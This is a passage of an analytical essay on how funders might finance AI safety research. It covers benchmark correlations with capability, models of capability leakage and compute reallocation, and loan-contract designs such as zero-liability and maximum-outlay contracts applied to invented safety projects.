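In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to separate safety from capability with data. The title is their word for passing off capability improvements as progress on safety. They studied benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, to find out whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark is safer or just more capable.

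They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weighting that best separates the models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

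They counted any correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The team summarized the other results in a post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*.

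| Correlation with capability | What the benchmarks test |
|---|---|
| High | Matching human preferences; truthfulness; overseeing work that people struggle to check; resisting a fixed set of attacks |
| Fairly low | Bias; resisting attacks that adapt to the model; on some measures, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); withholding knowledge useful for weapons |

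About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on the other half, since problems that shrink as models improve can be left to the people improving the models. By this argument, a funder's grants would also add more in the other half, where progress is less likely without them. The argument fits the companies' focus on human feedback, since matching human preferences is one of the highly correlated areas.

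But a high correlation can also mean that the benchmark is bad. Some alignment researchers worry that a model's abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations while its good behaviour won't. Ren and colleagues reply that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't give funders a reason to think the problem will go away on its own.

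One reader of the post also objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work done on them, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. This reader warned that researchers could make a benchmark look independent of capability by including more models with special safety training. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations aren't causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point. Another reader noted that a benchmark can correlate strongly with capability while its scores barely move, so nobody could pass off a more capable model as a big safety advance.

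The correlations also change over time. The team found that one truthfulness benchmark had been less correlated with capability among weaker models, and expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now more than two years old, so a funder shouldn't rely on the individual figures. The method is still useful, and anyone with scores for newer models can repeat it.

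### Measuring the capability part of each grant

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes turning this measure into a rule for grants. An independent body would arrange for AI companies to share compute and data, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the fees on alignment research. That research would need to make AI safe before competition pushes the leading company to release a dangerous system.

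Some of the research will speed up the companies instead. Let ρ (rho) be the capability part of the spending, from 0 for pure safety work to 1 for pure capability work. In simplified notation, the fund gets there in time if

*m* × [*a*(1 − ρ) − *c*ρ] > *k*

where *m* is the rate of spending, *a* is how much a pound of pure safety work helps, *c* is how much a pound of pure capability work hurts, and *k* reflects how fast the companies are moving anyway. More spending helps only if the bracket is positive, which means that ρ has to be below a critical value:

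ρ < *a* / (*a* + *c*)

The critical value is lower when a lot of safety work remains, and higher when the leading company is far from release.

With made-up values of *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, the critical value of ρ is 0.75. The fund needs three times as much money at ρ = 0.5 as it would for pure safety work, and fifteen times as much at ρ = 0.7. At 0.75 or above, no amount of money is enough, and the fund can only fix this by choosing different projects.

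Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that safety has progressed at its current rate from the start. Kapelko also works through a stricter version in which safety builds up gradually. In that version, quadrupling a large budget roughly halves the time needed to reach safety, but cuts the time available to about a quarter if capability progress comes mainly from leakage. So when any of the money leaks into capability, spending beyond some point makes things worse.

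Kapelko suggests measuring ρ for every proposed grant, publishing the result, and funding only projects safely below the critical value. The underlying model assumes a steady flow of deals, a fixed return on each pound, and a race between a leader and a follower. Kapelko admits that nobody has estimated the main quantities well and that some capability component will always remain. Researchers also have no agreed way to score interpretability work, because work that helps detect attacks on a model may also help people design them.

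A more basic objection is that Ren and colleagues measured how benchmark scores vary across finished models, which is nothing like ρ. Two teams could both set out to raise a truthfulness score, one by training a larger model and the other by teaching an existing model to admit ignorance. The benchmark's correlation would be the same for both, but only the first team would have built a more capable model. A correlation of 60% also doesn't mean that 60% of the money goes into capability. And the funder needs a figure for ρ before the work has produced anything to measure.

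Kapelko argues that the rule would at worst reproduce current practice, in which funders don't measure ρ. That seems too optimistic. A bad measure could lead funders to reject the team teaching a model to admit ignorance, and applicants would soon learn which benchmarks get a proposal approved. The critical value is more useful as a warning than as a threshold for approval. Extending the model to ordinary grants suggests that a funder should determine whether σ is positive before deciding how much to spend.

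### When moving compute to safety raises the danger

Gan's model of an AI company gives conditions under which moving resources from capability research to safety research reduces risk, and one under which it doesn't. The risk in question is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of this risk builds up month by month while a powerful AI model is in use, and some comes with each step to a more capable one.

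When the company moves compute from capability research to safety research, it learns more about safety. It also slows capability progress, which gives researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. But the company then spends more months with each model it already has, and something could go wrong in any of those months.

In Gan's baseline, the extra learning time reduces the danger over five times as much as the extra months add to it. If safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as in the baseline, slowing down is harmful on its own. Moving the compute can still be worthwhile because of the knowledge it produces, and at a tenth of baseline productivity it still lowers the danger overall. It clearly raises the danger when safety research produces no knowledge and some danger builds up with time, because it then only prolongs the company's exposure.

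Applying this to grants is an inference, because a foundation doesn't control a company's chips. Hiring someone away from capability research is like moving compute out of it, because both slow capability progress. Paying a researcher who would otherwise have left AI adds safety work without slowing that progress. If the safety work is useless, paying that researcher wastes money, whereas hiring someone away from capability research could leave people exposed to dangerous models for longer.

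The numbers depend on strong assumptions, including two risk figures that were not measured. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would cut this chance to 40%. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level. It includes only one company and uses a limit on delays to represent its rivals.

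Gan also considers safety research that advances capability. In 3 of the 13 versions of the model that deal with uncertainty, a unit of safety compute speeds up capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. On the smallest budget tested, a regulator who has to fix the division of compute in advance can end up with a catastrophe probability 5.9 percentage points higher than with the best informed choice. In Gan's main case, knowing whether this spillover exists would remove the whole gap, while knowing whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it.

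Gan's reasoning is quite different from Kapelko's, although this looks like support for Kapelko. In the main case of Gan's model, the spillover itself raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.05% to 58.68%. It matters because it keeps capability closer to schedule, so customers lose less from safety research and a regulator who knew this would do more of it. Kapelko's fund would instead refuse the grant if the spillover were large enough. Kapelko's approach seems closer to a foundation's position, since a foundation that wants safer AI gains little from keeping a company on schedule.

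Either way, somebody has to tell the two kinds of research apart, which is hard even inside a company. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated safety's share of its research compute at about 6%, using best-effort labels for a single week.

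## Loans when only the applicant knows the risk

A funder that can't observe a project's success probability *p* can still choose the terms of its offer, and different terms attract different teams. Economists have studied this most thoroughly for bank loans, where the borrower usually knows more about the risk than the bank does.

### Who leaves when the interest rate rises

Banks often refuse borrowers who are willing to pay a higher interest rate. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains this by adverse selection. A borrower whose project fails repays little or nothing, so a high rate mostly hurts borrowers who expect to succeed. As the rate rises, the safest borrowers drop out first. Beyond some point the bank earns less by charging more, so it keeps the rate down and turns away some applicants who look just like the ones it accepts.

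Six years later, *Too much investment* (de Meza and Webb, 1987) reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, lenders fund too many projects, and a higher interest rate helps by driving out the bad ones.

*Financing New Investments under Asymmetric Information* (Boadway and Keen, 2004) explains that the two models differ in what the lender knows. Stiglitz and Weiss assume that the lender knows a project's expected revenue, *pR*, but not its risk. De Meza and Webb assume that the lender knows *R*, what the project earns if it succeeds, but not *p*, its probability of success.

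The table below gives the expected profit for the teams behind three invented projects at three interest rates. Each project costs £500,000, and a lender covers all of it with a loan repaid only if the project succeeds. Each team could make £50,000 by doing something else, so it drops out when its expected profit falls below that.

| Project | 25% interest | 60% interest | 90% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
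| Safe: 80% chance of £1 million | £300,000 | £160,000 | £40,000 |
| Risky, same expected revenue: 20% chance of £4 million | £675,000 | £640,000 | £610,000 |
| Risky, same revenue on success: 20% chance of £1 million | £75,000 | £40,000 | £10,000 |

Stiglitz and Weiss's lender faces a mixture of safe and risky teams. At 90% interest, the safe teams leave and the risky ones stay. If nine applicants in ten are safe, the lender collects an average of £592,000 per loan at 60% interest, but only £190,000 at 90%.

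De Meza and Webb's lender faces a mixture of the first and third. The risky team drops out first, at 60% interest, and the lender is better off without it because its project costs £500,000 and brings in only £200,000 on average. At 25% interest the team would have gone ahead, because the lender bears the loss.

In symbols, with everything as a multiple of the project's cost, the team's expected profit is

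*p*[*R* − (1 + *r*)] − *y*

where *r* is the interest rate and *y* is the income the team gives up. If all projects have the same *pR*, they differ only in the expected repayment, *p*(1 + *r*), which is largest for the safest team. If they all have the same *R*, the bracket is the same for everyone and the team with the highest *p* makes the most.

Stiglitz and Weiss's case also leads to the opposite policy from de Meza and Webb's, a subsidy for loans rather than a tax. Boadway and Keen find that when projects can differ in both *p* and *R*, lenders fund too many high-risk, high-return projects and too few low-risk, low-return ones, so a single tax or subsidy can't generally correct both mistakes.

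Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Delegated Monitoring in Public-Private Credit Programs*, models a government that lends through venture capitalists. In this model, the same programme can shut out some creditworthy firms because screening is imperfect, and let some risky firms borrow too much because subsidies weaken the incentive to monitor. The paper's evidence is a simulation and some descriptive American data, so it doesn't establish that this happens in practice.

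Nobody seems to know which assumption fits AI safety research better. Teams selling similar tools to the same few AI companies might all earn about the same if they succeed, as de Meza and Webb assume. Teams that choose between a modest tool and an ambitious one might be more like Stiglitz and Weiss's borrowers.

### The range worth supporting

Like de Meza and Webb, Lach and colleagues assume that every successful project earns the same known *R*. They add an external benefit, σ, and private investors. A team can take money from the investors or from the funder, but not from both. The funder knows the project's cost and has an unbiased estimate of σ. The team and the investors know *p*, but the funder doesn't. A failed project is worth nothing to anyone. In the simplest version, the funder can also check that the team does the work. Hidden effort changes the answer and needs separate treatment.

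The funder offers a success-repaid loan. The team pays a share *b* of the cost, the self-financing share, and the funder lends the remaining 1 − *b*. If the project succeeds, the team repays (1 − *b*)(1 + *r*). The project's expected net value to society is then

*W* = *p*(*R* + σ) − 1 − λ(1 − *b*)[1 − *p*(1 + *r*)]

The first term is what a success is worth to everyone, multiplied by its probability. The 1 is the cost of the project. The last term is the extra cost of using the funder's money, which applies only to the part of the loan the funder doesn't expect to get back.

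Lending to a team that investors would fund is pointless. By the private funding test, this rules out every project with *p* of at least 1/(β*R*), where β is the factor by which investors' advice multiplies *p*.

The lower limit takes a little more work. Since money is worth more to the funder than to the team, the best loan recovers as much as the team will agree to. The team expects to pay *b* + *p*(1 − *b*)(1 + *r*) in all, and it won't agree to pay more than its expected revenue, *pR*. Setting the two equal and substituting into *W* gives

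*W* = (1 + λ)*pR* + *p*σ − (1 + λ)

This is positive only if *p* is above 1/(*R* + σ/(1 + λ)). The funder should therefore support projects in the range

1/(*R* + σ/(1 + λ)) ≤ *p* < 1/(β*R*)

For the invented projects A, B and D, *R* = 4, σ = 4 and λ = 0.5. With β = 1.1, the range runs from 0.15 to 0.227. The monitoring tool (B) is inside the range at 0.2, the evaluation tool (A) is above it at 0.5, and the long shot (D) is below it at 0.1. As with the private funding test, applying these limits to AI safety projects is an inference.

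The lower limit is below 0.1875, where B breaks even with a plain grant, because a loan brings some of the money back.

A larger external benefit widens the range. If σ were 10, the lower limit would fall to 0.094 and even D would deserve support. The range disappears when σ is no more than (β − 1)(1 + λ)*R*, which is 0.6 here. So the funder should leave one of these £500,000 projects to investors, whatever its *p*, if it would bring other people £300,000 or less. A project that would do other people more harm than good never qualifies for support.

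### Building the loan

The funder knows the range but not which applicants are in it. Suppose it lends the whole cost and takes all the revenue, so that *b* = 0 and *r* = *R* − 1. A's team will go to an investor, since this loan would leave it with nothing. But B's and D's teams get nothing whether they accept or refuse, so D's team has no reason not to apply. The funder could ask each team for its *p* and lend only to those in the range, but no team without an investor would have a reason to tell the truth.

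Lach and colleagues solve this by changing both terms slightly. The funder leaves the team a little of the revenue and asks it to risk a little of its own money. Let the interest rate be

*r* = *R* − 1 − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small number. A successful team then repays (1 − *b*)(*R* − ε) and keeps *bR* + (1 − *b*)ε. Its expected profit is

*p*[*bR* + (1 − *b*)ε] − *b*

The funder wants this to be exactly zero for a team at the lower limit, where 1/*p* = *R* + σ/(1 + λ). Setting the profit to zero and dividing by *p* gives

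*b*[*R* + σ/(1 + λ)] = *bR* + (1 − *b*)ε

The *bR* cancels, leaving *b*σ/(1 + λ) = (1 − *b*)ε, and therefore

*b* = ε(1 + λ) / (σ + ε(1 + λ))

A team below the lower limit now expects to lose money, because it will almost certainly lose its stake and the reward is small. A team above the limit expects to gain, but the gain rises only slowly with *p*. The profit from a deal with an investor rises steeply, so the teams most likely to succeed prefer the investor. Teams sort themselves by choosing whether to apply, so nobody has to reveal a probability.

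As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the team's stake, and the set of teams that accept gets closer to the target range. The loan approaches the zero-liability contract, in which the funder pays almost the whole cost and takes almost all the revenue. The funder pays this much, even though its money is the expensive kind, because teams like B's would refuse to put in much of their own for so little of the revenue.

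### How the three teams choose

With ε = 0.1, the interest rate is 2.9, or 290%, and the team's stake is 0.15/4.15, or 3.6% of the cost. On a £500,000 project the team puts in about £18,000 and the funder lends £482,000. If the tool works and brings in £2 million, the team repays £1.88 million and keeps £120,000.

B's team has a 20% chance of that £120,000, worth £24,000, so it expects to make £6,000 after its stake. With no investor willing to fund it, the team accepts the loan. D's team has a 10% chance, worth £12,000, so it expects to lose £6,000 and declines. A's team would make £42,000 from the loan but can make £600,000 with an investor, so it declines too.

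The table compares this offer with others. It gives each team's expected profit as a multiple of the project's cost, and the last column shows which teams would take the offer rather than accept an investor's or drop the project.

| Offer | A (*p* = 0.5) | B (*p* = 0.2) | D (*p* = 0.1) | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investor | 1.2 | −0.12 | −0.56 | |
| Full grant | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Everyone |
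| Interest-free loan, 20% stake | 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | *p* from 0.06 to 0.67 |
| Interest-free loan, 50% stake | 1.25 | 0.2 | −0.15 | *p* from 0.14 to 0.56 |
| Zero-liability contract, ε = 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.012 | −0.012 | *p* from 0.15 to 0.232 |

The zero-liability contract attracts almost exactly the right teams. The only exceptions are teams between 0.227 and 0.232, which accept the contract although an investor would have funded them. With ε = 0.01, the upper end of this range falls to 0.2277.

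A full grant attracts all three teams. A's team turns down an investor to take it, because the grant is worth 2.0 to the team and the investor's offer is worth 1.2. Society ends up £450,000 worse off than if the investor had paid. Of that, £250,000 is the extra cost of using the funder's money, and £200,000 is lost because the investor would have raised the project's chance of success. The grant to D wastes another £350,000. The grant to B does £50,000 of net good, whereas a loan to B does £247,000, because the funder expects to get £376,000 back.

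Governments lend on very different terms. In an earlier version of the paper, Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2017) report that every loan scheme they examined in OECD countries charged no interest or only nominal interest. Many grant and loan schemes also made applicants pay about 20% to 80% of the cost. The two interest-free loans in the table are of this kind, and A's team would accept either.

Lach and colleagues suggest that the reason is partly political. An agency that backs safe projects can point to its successes when it asks for next year's budget, while the money wasted on work that would have happened anyway isn't visible. The agency may also want the proceeds from profitable projects in case its funding runs out. Four in five projects like B would fail, so a scheme aimed at them would be hard to defend to a parliamentary committee.

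There may also be good reasons not to lend at 290%. The sorting assumes that investors know *p*, applicants judge it correctly, the funder can see and collect the revenue, and teams gain nothing merely from being funded. The calculations below test each assumption on the invented projects. They extend the model and are not results from Lach and colleagues' paper.

### Investors who can't tell A from D

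Suppose investors know that a successful tool earns £2 million and that there are three teams like D's for every one like A's, but they can't tell A from D. The average *p* is 0.2. Even with the investors' help, the average project brings in only £440,000, so the investors refuse everyone.

This hardly hurts the funder. A's team now compares the loan's £42,000 with nothing, so it accepts, while D's team still declines. The funder lends A's team £482,000, expects £940,000 back, and funds a good project that would not otherwise have happened. The same applies to a nonprofit that can't sell shares, however good its prospects.

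The loan is less useful when investors are too generous. If there is one A for every D, the average *p* is 0.3 and the average project brings in £660,000. Investors can pay the full cost of both kinds and break even by taking 76% of the revenue. D's team then expects £53,000 and goes ahead, although its project is not worth the cost to society. This is de Meza and Webb's problem of too much investment, and the loan can't fix it because D's team never applies for it.

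### Applicants who are wrong about themselves

Stiglitz and Weiss note that their probabilities are subjective, and that the bank and the borrower may see the same project differently. The loan sorts teams by their beliefs about *p*, which may be wrong.

Suppose D's team thinks its chance of success is 20%, when it is really 10%. It expects to make £6,000, as B's team does, so it accepts the loan. But it will lose £6,000 on average, and the cost to society is £247,000, which cancels all the good done by the loan to B.

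Even a more overconfident team would end up taking the loan. If it believed that *p* was 0.5, it would try investors first, but they know better and would refuse. The team only has to believe that *p* is above 0.15 to take the loan. An underconfident team makes the opposite mistake. If B's team put its chances at 14%, it would not apply for a loan intended for projects like B.

If neither the applicant nor the funder knows a project's risk, the problem is smaller, because the funder can still act on a correct estimate of the average risk. The funder loses when applicants, on average, overestimate their chances of success. In new fields with few completed projects, applicants have little opportunity to find out that they are too hopeful.

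The narrow margins make this worse, since only £12,000 separates B's expected gain from D's expected loss on a project that costs £500,000. A team would have to judge its own odds quite precisely for so small a difference to guide its decision.

### Collecting the money

A team that succeeds owes the funder 94% of its revenue. If it persuades the funder that the project failed, it keeps £2 million instead of £120,000. If the only penalty for a team caught lying is losing the full £2 million, lying earns more on average unless the funder catches at least 94% of false reports. A team could also license the tool cheaply to a friendly company, or use it to win consulting work, and truthfully report almost no sales.

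Boadway and Keen assume that a lender can learn a project's true revenue by paying for an audit, and that it audits only the borrowers who say they have failed. Extending the loan model in this way raises the lower limit to

*p* ≥ (1 + *c*) / (*R* + σ/(1 + λ) + *c*)

where *c* is the cost of an audit as a share of the project's cost. A £25,000 audit raises the limit only from 0.15 to 0.156, so auditing every failure is affordable if audits work. Whether an auditor could put a value on a safety tool that a company uses internally is more doubtful.

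The funder also has to know *R* in advance, because the repayment is a fixed sum. B's team will decline the loan if it expects the tool to bring in even 2% less than £2 million, and D's team will accept if it expects 4% more. No funder can forecast a new safety tool's sales that accurately.

If projects have the same expected revenue but different risks, as in Stiglitz and Weiss's model, the fixed repayment deters the safer ones and attracts the riskier ones. For example, a project with a 40% chance of earning £1 million and one with a 10% chance of earning £4 million both have the same expected revenue as B, and neither would find an investor. The team with the safer project declines the loan because the £1.88 million repayment is more than the project could earn. The team with the riskier project accepts and expects to make £194,000.

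A share of the revenue works much better than a fixed sum. Lach and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent in their model, where *R* is known. They are not equivalent when *R* is uncertain. If the funder asked for 94% of the tool's revenue, with the same £18,000 stake, any team that expected more than £300,000 in revenue would accept. B's team would still apply if it thought a success would bring in only £1.6 million, and D's would stay away unless it hoped for more than £3 million. Both the safer and the riskier projects would apply, and both would be worth funding. This fits a finding about the original lending problem. Stiglitz (1995) acknowledges in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs can sell shares instead of borrowing.

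A funder that can't collect anything from successful teams could instead reimburse teams that fail. Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025) propose this for drugs that treat diseases of poor countries in *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*. The company pays for its own trial, and the funder reimburses part of the cost if the drug fails. They find that this is the best policy for tuberculosis drugs if testing costs less than $1 billion, because a successful drug would earn a moderate profit without further help.

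For the invented tools, a payment of £235,000 on failure would keep out every team with a *p* below 0.15, just as the loan does. A successful team would gain only £235,000 by pretending to have failed, compared with £1.88 million under the loan. But each team would first have to find £500,000. A's team would also expect £618,000, slightly more than from an investor, so the funder would be paying for work that didn't need its help.

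None of these arrangements suits project C, the theoretical result, because it has no revenue.

### When the funding is itself the reward

In the model a team cares only about the revenue it keeps. Real applicants also get salaries, and winning competitive funding can help a career whether or not the research works. Suppose being funded is worth *v* to the team, as a share of the project's cost, over and above its next best option. Its expected profit under the loan becomes

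0.241*p* − 0.036 + *v*

If *v* is more than 0.036, this is positive even when *p* = 0. A team certain to fail would accept the loan if being funded were worth more to it than its £18,000 stake. Four months' pay at £54,000 a year would be enough for someone with no other job to go to. D's team would change its decision if being funded were worth only £6,000 to it.

This may be the most serious objection for safety research. Many applicants are small nonprofits whose staff may lose their jobs if the next application fails. If the project's budget includes their salaries, they can recover a small stake within months.

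The obvious answer is for the funder to raise the stake, *b*, and lower the interest rate together, so that a team with *v* = 0 still breaks even at *p* = 0.15. The last two columns show how much being funded would have to be worth before the wrong teams accepted.

| Team's stake | Interest rate | Highest *p* that accepts | D accepts above | A hopeless project accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
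| £18,000 | 290% | 0.232 | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| £50,000 | 270% | 0.241 | £17,000 | £50,000 |
| £150,000 | 186% | 0.292 | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| £250,000 | 33% | 0.469 | £83,000 | £250,000 |

If being funded is worth £50,000 to D's team, the funder needs a stake of at least £150,000 to keep that team out. Teams with a *p* between 0.227 and 0.292, which investors would have backed, now take the loan instead. The loan to B does £225,000 of net good instead of £247,000, because the team keeps more of the revenue.

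Those costs are bearable, but B's team may not have £150,000, which is a bigger problem. Every team like B's that drops out for lack of cash gives up the whole £247,000 that the smaller stake would have secured. A large stake also selects for wealth, which has little to do with whether a monitoring tool will work. If the team borrows the stake from a university or a friendly donor who won't ask for it back, the stake no longer deters anyone.

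Raising the interest rate to compensate for *v* doesn't help, because teams differ in how much they value being funded. Suppose the funder assumes that every team gains £50,000 from being funded, so it raises the stake to £68,000 and still leaves a successful team with £120,000. D's team then doesn't apply, but neither does a B team that has good jobs elsewhere and gains nothing from being funded. The funder can't tell from an application whether a team believes in its project or needs the salary.

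## Hidden effort and funding in stages

The zero-liability contract sorts applicants well because it leaves them almost nothing to gain. If project B's monitoring tool works, the team keeps £120,000 of the £2 million in revenue. The calculations so far assume that the team does the work properly, but a funder often can't see whether it does, and a contract that takes 94% of the revenue then gives the team very little reason to try.

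Suppose half of B's £500,000 budget pays for a prototype and basic tests, and the other half pays for slow, careful work, such as running the tool on many models and looking for ways users could evade it. A team that skips the careful work cuts its chance of success from 20% to 4%, but frees £250,000, or staff time worth that much, for something else.

The careful work raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points. When success is worth only £120,000 to the team, that increase is worth £19,200 to them, so they skip the careful work. Society then gets a 4% chance of £4 million, worth £160,000 on average, from basic work that cost £250,000.

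The contract also no longer separates D, the long shot, from the other projects. D's team turned the loan down when it had to spend all the money on the project. Now the team can put in £18,000, do the basic work and keep £250,000 for itself, so it accepts.

### How much the team must keep

Lach and colleagues add this problem to their loan model by letting the team choose between full and partial effort. Let *q* be the cost of the basic work as a share of the project's full cost, and let *k* be the fraction of the success probability that is left if the team does nothing more. For B, *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2. A successful team keeps its revenue minus the repayment:

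*K* = *R* − (1 − *b*)(1 + *r*)

With full effort, the team's expected profit is *pK* − *b*. With partial effort, it is *kpK* − *b* + (1 − *q*), because the team saves the cost of the careful work. The team works properly if the first is at least as large as the second. The stake *b* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*p* ≥ [(1 − *q*) / (1 − *k*)] × (1 / *K*)

For B, the fraction in square brackets is 0.625. With *p* = 0.2, *K* has to be at least 3.125, so the team must keep at least £1,562,500 of its £2 million, and the funder can ask for at most £437,500 back.

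The stake has no effect on effort because the team pays it whether or not it works hard. A repayment that is due only after success reduces the incentive to work hard, because it acts as a tax on succeeding. A funder that wants both effort and some of its money back should therefore collect as much as possible through the stake and less through the repayment. Lach and colleagues call this a maximum outlay contract, in which the team puts in as much as it can afford and borrows the rest at a lower interest rate.

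If B's team can afford £250,000, the funder lends the other £250,000 at 75% interest. The team does the careful work and expects to make £62,500. The loan does about £219,000 of net good, compared with £247,000 when the funder could check the work. If the funder asked the team to put in only £50,000 and kept the repayment the same, the team would work no harder, but it would expect to make £200,000 more at the funder's expense.

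D's team also wants this contract. It puts in £250,000, spends that much on the basic work and keeps the loan. It loses nothing overall and has a 2% chance of keeping £1.56 million. Society loses about £291,000, more than it gains from B. A large stake keeps weak teams out only if they have to spend the loan on the project.

### Why two contracts are enough

Lach and colleagues prove that a funder who doesn't know *p* never needs a menu of more than two contracts, even when teams have different prospects.

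Under any one contract, a team that works fully expects a profit of *pK* − *b*, which is a straight line in *p*. If the funder offers several contracts and each team picks its favourite, the most promising teams pick the ones with the largest *K*, so profit rises more and more steeply with *p*. Because the funder's money is costly, the funder wants to leave the teams as little profit as possible. The lowest profit curve that satisfies these conditions is a straight line, which means a single contract.

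A second contract for better teams wouldn't increase effort either, because a contract that makes one team work fully will also make every team with a higher *p* work fully. By the same reasoning, one contract is enough for all the teams that will do only basic work. The best choice for them is again the zero-liability contract, but with the loan cut to the cost of the basic work so that they have nothing left over to pocket.

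The funder should usually offer only one of the two contracts. Suppose it offers both, and the most the team can pay plus the cost of the basic work is no more than the full cost of the project. A team can then take the maximum outlay contract, do only the basic work and at least break even, with a chance of a large payment on top. The zero-liability contract offers it almost nothing, so no team chooses it. B just meets the condition, since the team's maximum payment and the cost of the basic work are £250,000 each, which add up to the full cost of £500,000.

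The result still holds if the funder doesn't know *R*. Two teams with the same *p* but different revenues rank the contracts in the same order, so adding contracts to the menu would not separate them. The funder still has to decide what interest rate to charge.

### What the simulations found

The formulas don't show which contract does more good, so Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021) simulate both in *Online Appendix for Government Financing of R&D*. They use American data to set the private return, the spread of success probabilities and external benefits, the cost of funds, the cost of partial effort, the team's own money and the value of investors' advice. In the main version, investors raise the probability of success by 12% and fund a fifth of all projects without government help.

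The table gives the results when 1 + λ = 1.25, so each dollar of public money costs society $1.25. All gains are relative to a market with no public support. Total gain is the percentage rise in net social value under the best loan contract, and the last four columns give the net gain for each dollar a scheme costs. The "full grant" covers whatever the team can't pay and doesn't have to be repaid.

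| Social return ÷ private return | Best loan contract | Total gain | Best contract, per dollar | Full grant, per dollar | Interest-free loan, per dollar | Investor subsidy, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Zero-liability | 0.4% | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | Zero-liability | 6.7% | 1.2 | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0.49 |
| 2 | Zero-liability | 17.5% | 2.7 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | Full grant | 56.4% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 2.06 |
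| 3 | Full grant | 86.9% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 3.25 |

When the social return is twice the private return, as is roughly the case for A, B and D, a dollar spent on zero-liability loans yields a net gain of $2.70. A dollar spent on full grants yields one cent, and interest-free loans, which many governments offer, produce a small net loss. Grants also look good only if public money is fairly cheap. If each dollar costs society $2, the zero-liability loan still yields $1.60, while the full grant loses 37 cents.

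Lach and colleagues tried 20 combinations of external benefit and cost of funds, and the zero-liability contract was the best loan in 17 of them. In the other three, the external benefit was large and the cost of public funds was low, and the best contract was a maximum outlay contract in the form of a full grant. The zero-liability contract would still have produced total gains of about 27% to 35% in those three cases.

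These results depend heavily on the assumption that *k* = *q*, which means that half the work for half the money gives half the chance of success. If a team stops early, the funder has in effect bought a smaller project with the same chance of success per dollar. B, however, loses four-fifths of its chance when its team does half the work, and a zero-liability loan for the basic half would not be worth making. How much safety research is like B is a matter of judgement. Tools that have to withstand attackers seem likely to be, because a careless test can miss the one weakness that matters.

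The same assumption explains why the best maximum outlay contract turns into a grant. When *k* = *q*, the effort condition becomes *pK* ≥ 1, so the team must expect to keep revenue worth the full cost of the project. B's team can't, because even if it keeps everything, a 20% chance of £2 million is worth only £400,000. The funder would have to pay it extra to work properly. In the simulations, the best terms went beyond a full grant, and Lach and colleagues capped them at that level.

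The paper describes its simulations as illustrative. The data come from commercial start-ups, so applying the results to AI safety is an inference. The data don't cover projects without revenue, such as C.

### Subsidising investors instead

A government can also pay part of what private investors put into a project. Investors then need a smaller share of the revenue to break even, which makes them willing to back riskier projects and leaves the team a larger share, so it has more incentive to work. The government also benefits from the investors' advice and their knowledge of *p*. But investors still ignore the external benefit, and they collect the subsidy even on projects they would have funded anyway.

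Suppose the funder pays the whole £250,000 that an investor would have put into B. The investor no longer needs a share, so the team keeps all the revenue. With advice raising its chance of success to 22%, the team has good reason to do the careful work, and the subsidy does £255,000 of net good. D's team would still skip the careful work, so the investor turns that team away. A's investor takes the subsidy too, which wastes £125,000.

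The subsidy performs well, but the best rate in every simulation was between 125% and 183%. Lach and colleagues capped the rate at 100%, partly because investors might otherwise sign up just to be paid. Even at 100%, investors have none of their own money at stake. The model assumes that they still turn away projects like D, though it is hard to see why they would make the effort.

### Which ranking matters to a foundation

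In the bottom row of the table, the full grant produces the largest total gain of any loan contract, 86.9%, but only 51 cents per dollar, compared with $3.25 for the investor subsidy. The grant's total is large because it gets every project started, including the four-fifths that investors refuse. But it also pays for many weak projects and some that needed no help, which lowers the gain per dollar.

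At these gains per pound, a £100 million grant scheme would produce a net gain of £51 million, and a £10 million investor subsidy would produce £32.5 million. A government that can have only one of them, and can raise the money at the assumed cost, should choose the grants, because the £51 million already allows for the harm done by taxation. A foundation with £10 million should choose the subsidy, because even if it could run a tenth of the grant scheme, it would gain only £5.1 million.

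A foundation with a fixed budget should therefore rank schemes by gain per pound. The two rankings would agree if λ were set correctly, since λ measures what the money could do elsewhere. A foundation that could gain £3.25 per pound from another scheme has a far higher λ than the 0.25 used here. When the simulations use 1 + λ = 1.75, full grants no longer lead, even in the case with the largest external benefits.

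However, the figures are averages over a whole scheme, so an extra pound may do less good than the average one. Investors can only back the projects they find, and with a very large subsidy they would soon run out of good ones.

### Paying for a pilot first

All the contracts so far commit the money at the start. Paying in stages lets the funder stop if the early work goes badly.

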